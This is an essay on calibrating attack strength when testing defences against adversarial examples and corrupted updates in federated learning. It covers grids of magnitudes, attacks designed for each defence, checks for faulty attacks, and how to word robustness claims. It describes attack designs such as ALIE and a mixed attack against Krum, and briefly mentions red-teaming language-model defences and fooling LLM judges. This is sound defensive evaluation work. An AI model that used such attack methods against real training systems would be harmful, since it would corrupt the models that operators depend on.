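Researchers have published much advice on testing defences, but little of it covers how to search for an attack's magnitude. A full procedure must combine that advice with steps that follow from the arguments for and against tuning. This procedure suits testers who want to know how well a learner performs against the worst attack its threat model allows.

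### Published guidelines

The best-known guidelines, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), date from a time when most new defences against adversarial examples failed soon after publication. They include a checklist of the mistakes behind these failures. They ask for a precise threat model, attacks designed with full knowledge of the defence, and a report of every attack setting and how the testers chose it. They also warn against following the checklist mechanically, because a useless defence could satisfy every item.

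Two years later, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) noted in *Indicators of Attack Failure* that the thirteen defences Tramèr and colleagues broke had come out after the checklist. They blamed the difficulty of applying the advice by hand, and wrote automatic tests for some of the mistakes. Many researchers now rely on AutoAttack instead. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), for example, cites the checklist and then runs AutoAttack on 1,024 images.

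The most detailed guidelines for learning from corrupted updates come from a more recent paper, *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025), which surveys 50 papers on defences for federated learning. About 40 per cent of them used simple attacks such as random noise or flipped signs, and about 30 per cent used only MNIST, on which even strong attacks do little harm. Khan and colleagues recommend testing each defence against both attacks tailored to it and the strongest published attacks.

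Nasr and colleagues advise developers of language-model defences to spend some time trying to break their own defence by hand, and to make it easy for outsiders to try too. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends testing with attacks held back during development and with new attacks that adapt to the finished defence.

None of these guidelines explains how to choose a range of magnitudes. The closest advice is for comparing optimisers, which requires finding a good learning rate for each. *DeepOBS* (2019), a benchmark for optimisers, tries learning rates spaced by ratios and recommends the same computing budget for every method. The table lists the steps of a procedure for calibrating attack strength and the basis for each step.

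| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Fix one budget for all learners | Guidance from Carlini and colleagues |
| List the attack's free parameters | Inference, extending their advice to report all settings |
| Express the magnitude in natural units | Common practice, though not a published rule |
| Space the grid by ratios | Inference from the practice in *DeepOBS* |
| Extend the grid until the damage peaks inside it or levels off | Inference |
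| Search equally hard against every learner | Inference from the advice in *DeepOBS* |
| Add an attack designed for each learner | Guidance from Carlini, Khan, Nasr and their colleagues |
| Freeze the defence's settings before the final search | Inference from the order in which defender and attacker move |
| Rerun the worst attack on fresh seeds | Inference from statistics |
| Publish the table of learner by magnitude | Partly guidance, since Carlini and colleagues ask for all attack settings |

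### Budget, free parameters and units

The tester sets the budget first because the right settings for a learner can depend on it. *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) gives a formula for the best step size that depends on $\lambda$, the worst-case error of the aggregation rule. On MNIST, Krum's $\lambda$ rises from 10.5 to 18 when the share of Byzantine workers rises from 0.3 to 0.4, which lowers the best step size by up to a quarter. A tester who changed the budget halfway through would have to tune the learners again.

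An attack's free parameters include its direction and magnitude, the round in which it starts, whether the magnitude may change between rounds, and how many of the corrupted workers take part. Listing them shows which ones the tester searched and which they left at a default, and each default restricts the attacker in a way that the threat model does not.

*Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (2026) tunes the learners but not the attacks. The experiments choose the learner's step size from three candidates, but they run inner product manipulation only at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and ALIE only at the $z$ from the 2019 formula.

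Natural units make a magnitude comparable between data sets and between learners. Baruch and colleagues already measure ALIE's magnitude in standard deviations of the workers' values. Inner product manipulation has a different unit, the length of the honest average $\bar m$. *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning* (2024), like ByzFL, uses the letter $\tau$ for both. When inner product manipulation sends $(1-\tau)\,\bar m$, the malicious vector lies $\tau \lVert \bar m \rVert$ away from the honest average. In units of the honest spread $\sigma$, the standard deviation in each coordinate, this distance is

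$$\tau\,\frac{\lVert \bar m \rVert}{\lVert \sigma \rVert}$$

Suppose the ratio of the two lengths is 2 early in training and 0.1 near the end, when the gradient has shrunk. At $\tau = 3$, the malicious vector starts 6 units from the average, far outside the honest spread, and ends 0.3 units away, well inside it. Because the same $\tau$ can be an obvious attack in one round and a hidden one in another, the tester should record both lengths during training.

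The units also matter when learners send different things. Some workers send a running average of their gradients that gives a weight of 0.9 to the past. If the noise is independent from round to round, the standard deviation of this average settles at

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-0.9}{1+0.9}} \approx 0.23$$

times that of a single gradient. An attack of 1.5 standard deviations on such a learner is only 0.34 standard deviations of the raw gradients. A tester who used the raw spread for every learner would need a much lower range of magnitudes here.

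### Choosing the grid

In an invented example, two learners, A and B, face an attacker that may send vectors of any length. The tester tries five scales, measured in standard deviations of the honest updates, and records how many percentage points of accuracy each learner loses.

| Scale | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of learner A | 2 | 6 | 11 | 7 | 3 |
| Loss of learner B | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 13 |

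If the grid had ended at 3, the worst losses would have been 11 points for A and 8 for B, and B would have looked safer. With the grid ending at 10, the worst losses are 11 for A and 13 for B, and A looks safer. The attacker and the learners are the same in both cases, so the ranking depends on where the grid ends.

In the table, A's loss peaks at a scale of 1 and falls on both sides, but B's largest loss is at the largest scale tested, so larger scales may do more harm. The tester adds scales of 30 and 100. B loses 15 points at both, and A loses 2. B's loss has levelled off, and the largest losses are now 11 points for A and 15 for B.

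Automated tuning has the same problem outside research on attacks. The documentation of TH Köln's forecasting tool, *model selection.boundary*, describes a setting that reached 98.9 per cent of its permitted range and made the forecasts too flat. Widening the range and repeating the search fixed this. In *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019) found that changing the search range could overturn published rankings of optimisers, and they suggest that the range may explain these rankings better than any other single factor.

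Two equal losses in a row don't prove that the damage has stopped growing. The tester should check whether something in the learner would make it level off. For example, damage is bound to level off if the learner uses the median or a rule that shortens long vectors. It can also level off because accuracy has reached chance. If none of these applies, extending the grid by a value or two would be a sensible precaution that takes little extra compute.

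A's loss had already peaked, but the tester should still run A at 30 and 100, since a loss curve can have a second peak. Likewise, if a learner did worst at 0.1, the lower end of the range, the tester would have to add 0.03 and 0.01.

The rule about extending the grid applies only to free parameters. If the server refused any update more than 3 standard deviations from the average, a scale of 10 would fall outside the threat model. The grid should then end at 3, and B really would be safer.

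Ratios suit the grid because useful magnitudes can differ by factors of ten or a hundred. Five evenly spaced values from 0.1 to 10 would be roughly 0.1, 2.6, 5.1, 7.5 and 10, with nothing near A's peak at 1. On a grid spaced by ratios, each value is $r$ times the one before, and covering the range from $\tau_{\min}$ to $\tau_{\max}$ takes

$$1 + \frac{\log(\tau_{\max}/\tau_{\min})}{\log r}$$

values. From 0.1 to 100 this is 7 values with $r = \sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, and 11 with $r = 2$. A peak inside the range is then never further from the nearest value than a factor of $\sqrt r$, which is about 1.8 on the coarser grid.

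A factor of 1.8 can still matter for a rule that switches abruptly. In the earlier example with eleven workers, Krum's error grows with the magnitude $s$ until Krum starts to reject the malicious value at about 1.77. The largest error found with a grid of 0.3, 1 and 3 is 2, but the true maximum is 2.77. Adding $\sqrt 3$, the geometric mean of 1 and 3, raises the error found to 2.73. It therefore makes sense to search coarsely first and then add values on both sides of the one that caused the largest error.

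When the search runs in every training round, it is harder to notice that it has reached the edge of its range. González and colleagues use ByzFL to choose each round's magnitude from a predefined range, but they report only the resulting accuracy. A tester using such a search should also record the chosen magnitudes. If the search picks the largest value in a third of the rounds, the range is probably too narrow.

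### Equal effort and designed attacks

Using the same grid for every learner is a good start, but it doesn't make the search equally thorough. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) compares two search ranges for one optimiser. Both look reasonable in advance, but they lead to different results with 20 trials each. A wide range spreads the trials thinly, and a narrow one may leave out the best setting.

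In the example, the tester can run all seven scales on both learners and then give each learner two more around its own worst scale. For A these are 0.55 and 1.7, where it loses 9 and 12 points. For B they are 17 and 55, where it loses 14 and 15. Each learner has now faced nine scales, though not the same nine, and the worst losses are 12 points for A and 15 for B. This follows the advice in Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance* to revise the search range between rounds of tuning.

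To test whether an attack has run for long enough, Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps and checking whether it succeeds more often. The same test works for a grid of magnitudes. If doubling the number of magnitudes increases A's worst loss by 1 point and B's by 6, the original search was much less complete for B.

They also note that moving most attack settings in one direction makes the attack stronger, so a tester in doubt should choose the stronger value. For example, more steps of gradient descent usually do more harm. The magnitude of an attack on training is an exception, because a larger value may get the attack filtered out.

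Varying the magnitude doesn't change the form of the attack, so each learner also needs an attack designed for it, based on how its defence works. For example, Krum outputs a single worker's vector, so only one Byzantine worker has to send the harmful vector, and the others can send whatever makes Krum more likely to select it. Baruch and colleagues suggest a mixed attack for an attacker who doesn't know whether the server has a defence. One worker sends an enormous vector, which ruins the plain mean, while the rest send inconspicuous vectors meant to get past robust rules.

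Such an attack could change the result of the example again. If somebody designed one that lowered A's score by 16 points, and equal effort against B produced no drop larger than 15, B would come out ahead. Ingenuity is harder to equalise than computing time, so the tester should at least record who worked on attacking each learner and for how many hours.

### Freezing the defence

The defence's settings have to stay fixed during the final search because a real attacker can respond to them, as the attacker in Lachnit and Karame's experiments does. If the tester changes the defence after seeing the final results, the search for an attack has to be run again.

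Before that point the defender may tune freely. *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* chooses step sizes under the most severe attack the operator expects, which fits a claim about the worst case. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) reserves 10 per cent of the data for choosing settings and another 10 per cent for the final test. However, it lists only two clipping limits, 0.1 and 10, in the search grid for centred clipping, a rival defence. If the best limit lies between them, centred clipping will look worse than it is.

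The final search should also include attacks not used for tuning. Carlini and colleagues warn that a defence can overfit to the attack used in training, even if that attack was the strongest known at the time. Choosing a defence's settings by their results against a particular attack carries a similar risk.

### Fresh runs and the full table

To avoid selection bias, the tester runs each learner's worst attack again with new random seeds and reports the new results. Floris and colleagues similarly tuned their attack on image classifiers using 100 images, then measured accuracy on 1,000 others. The settings they chose varied considerably. In one version of the attack, the best learning rate was 4.1 for some classifiers and 9.6 for another.

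Suppose the fresh runs give an average loss of 11 points for A and 15 for B, and single runs have a standard deviation of 3 points. With $k$ runs per learner, the standard error of the difference is

$$3\sqrt{2/k}$$

The standard error is 1.9 points with five runs and 1.3 with ten. The 4-point gap is therefore about two standard errors with five runs and three with ten, so five runs leave some doubt about the order.

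Readers need the full table of losses for each learner at each attack magnitude, because the worst values alone don't show whether a peak lay at the edge of the tested range. The table also lets them apply a different threat model. For example, an operator whose server rejects large updates could look up the losses at magnitudes up to 3 and choose B. *SoK* (2025), a benchmark of poisoning attacks and defences, reports that most studies in this field use inconsistent configurations, and a complete table makes such differences visible.

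Carlini and colleagues advise against huge tables of nearly identical attacks and prefer a short table of varied, carefully tuned ones. A paper can put a short table with one row per learner in the main text and the full grid in an appendix. The appendix should give the accuracy without an attack, the best and final accuracy in each run, the number of seeds and the spread across them. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) likewise argues against relying on a single number taken at the end of training, because an attack's effect can appear and disappear over time.

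### Signs that an attack has failed

A learner can survive because the attack was faulty. One check is to run the same suite of attacks on an undefended learner, which aggregates with the plain mean. A single Byzantine worker can ruin that mean, so if the learner survives every attack, at least one necessary attack is missing or broken.

Not every attack has to pass this check on its own. When Baruch and colleagues ran ALIE on CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the workers Byzantine and $z = 1$, the mean lost 28 per cent of its accuracy, the trimmed mean 45 per cent, Bulyan 52 per cent and Krum 66 per cent. The attack worked, but its small shifts did less harm under the mean, which averages them with all the honest values. A much larger magnitude would have ruined the mean, so the undefended learner needs a tuned attack too.

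Sometimes the mean survives because the budget is very small. Khan and colleagues attacked a language model trained on posts by 342,477 users of the website Stack Overflow, with 50 users taking part in each round. The attack had no effect even on the plain mean. This may be good news for the operator, but if a defence did equally well in the same test, that would not show that the defence helped. To check that the attack code works, the tester can raise the share of malicious users until the mean collapses.

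The tester should also check that the worst damage never falls when the budget rises. It did fall for UCB in the experiments with corrupted rewards. Adding the best attack from the smaller budget to the candidates at the larger one usually fixes this. With Byzantine workers, the tester also has to keep the learner unchanged. Raising $f$ in the formula for Krum or the trimmed mean, as well as in the attack, changes the learner, and the new learner's loss may legitimately be smaller.

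A tuned attack should not make a learner perform better than it would without an attack, since corrupted workers can behave honestly. ALIE with its preset $z$ fails this check on the purchase data, where it raised Krum's accuracy.

With an unlimited budget, the attack must succeed. An attacker who can change every pixel by half the full range can turn any image plain grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. If measured accuracy stays above chance at that budget, the attack is missing changes that exist. In distributed training, the comparable test is to corrupt most of the workers. A rule that follows the majority should then fail, and if it still trains well, the attack is faulty. A server with its own clean data could be an exception.

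Pintor and colleagues turned the unlimited-budget check and five others into automatic tests for attacks that follow a gradient. The tests give a warning when:

- the gradient is zero or the program cannot compute it;
- the attack's objective varies by at least 10 per cent among random points very close to the input;
- the attack finds a successful change along the way but returns an unsuccessful one;
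- the last ten steps still account for at least 1 per cent of the total progress;
- the attack fools a stand-in model but not the real one;
- the attack fails even without a limit on the change.

The third fault is an ordinary programming error, and Pintor and colleagues found it in the four most widely used libraries of attacks.

Researchers repaired the attacks on several defences whose robustness was known to have been overstated, and tested each on 100 images. Defensive distillation had made the gradient impossible to compute. Once the attack worked around this, accuracy fell from 95 to 1 per cent. For a defence designed to detect altered images, accuracy fell from 77 to 1 per cent after the testers doubled the number of steps to 100 and rescaled the gradient. For another defence, a group of varied networks, it fell from 48 to 0 per cent when the attack took 100 steps instead of 10.

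The automatic tests can also raise doubts about good defences. On six published classifiers, several of them from RobustBench, an attack allowed to change the image without limit still failed on at least 2 of 10 images. These failures show that the attacks were imperfect, but not how much lower the true accuracy would be within the usual limit. An attack that triggers no warnings has only avoided these known faults, and Pintor and colleagues caution that a stronger attack may still exist.

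An attack can also appear to succeed when it has not. Studies of language models often use another model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and attackers can fool the judge as well as the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked their successful attacks by hand. In distributed training, a learner may fail because its learning rate is too high, and a run without an attack will show this.

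### Wording the claim

The tests a defence has passed determine what its inventors can claim. The table gives sample wordings, some with numbers from the example.

| Wording | What it requires |
|---|---|
| "Withstood this suite at these magnitudes" | A stated budget, a list of attacks and magnitudes, and an undefended learner that fails under the suite |
| "Lost 11 points at the most damaging scale we found between 0.1 and 100" | A grid on which the damage peaks or levels off, and fresh runs at the worst scale |
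| "Lost less than B under attacks tuned with equal effort" | The same budget and search effort, frozen settings, and a gap well above the noise |
| "Withstood attacks designed to break it" | Attackers who know the defence in full, and a record of their methods and hours |
| "Provably loses at most this much" | A proof that covers every attack within the threat model |

Testers should define "withstood" before the final search, for example as losing fewer than five points. The claim should also name the task. Khan and colleagues found that, with a fifth of the workers malicious, the trimmed mean lost less than 1 per cent of accuracy on MNIST but up to 50 per cent on CIFAR-10. In their tests, FLDetector, a defence that tries to identify malicious workers, missed none on MNIST and all on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters in which each worker has one person's writing.

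Calling a defence "robust in practice" requires evidence about deployment as well as a thorough search for attacks. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* argues that inventors should not make this claim if they have tested a defence only in simplified systems that make attacks unrealistically strong. No experiment can justify calling a defence "robust" without qualification, because a test can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken", as Nasr and colleagues put it.

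A proof supports a stronger claim, but only about the quantity and the cases it covers. The bound in *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* holds for every attack, but it limits an error in the training process and does not guarantee a particular accuracy. Proofs for image classifiers often do guarantee an accuracy, but Carlini and colleagues point out that they generally apply to a specific set of images. Such a proof can support the claim, for example, that no permitted attack lowers accuracy on those test images below 60 per cent. For new images, that figure is an estimate and should be reported as one.
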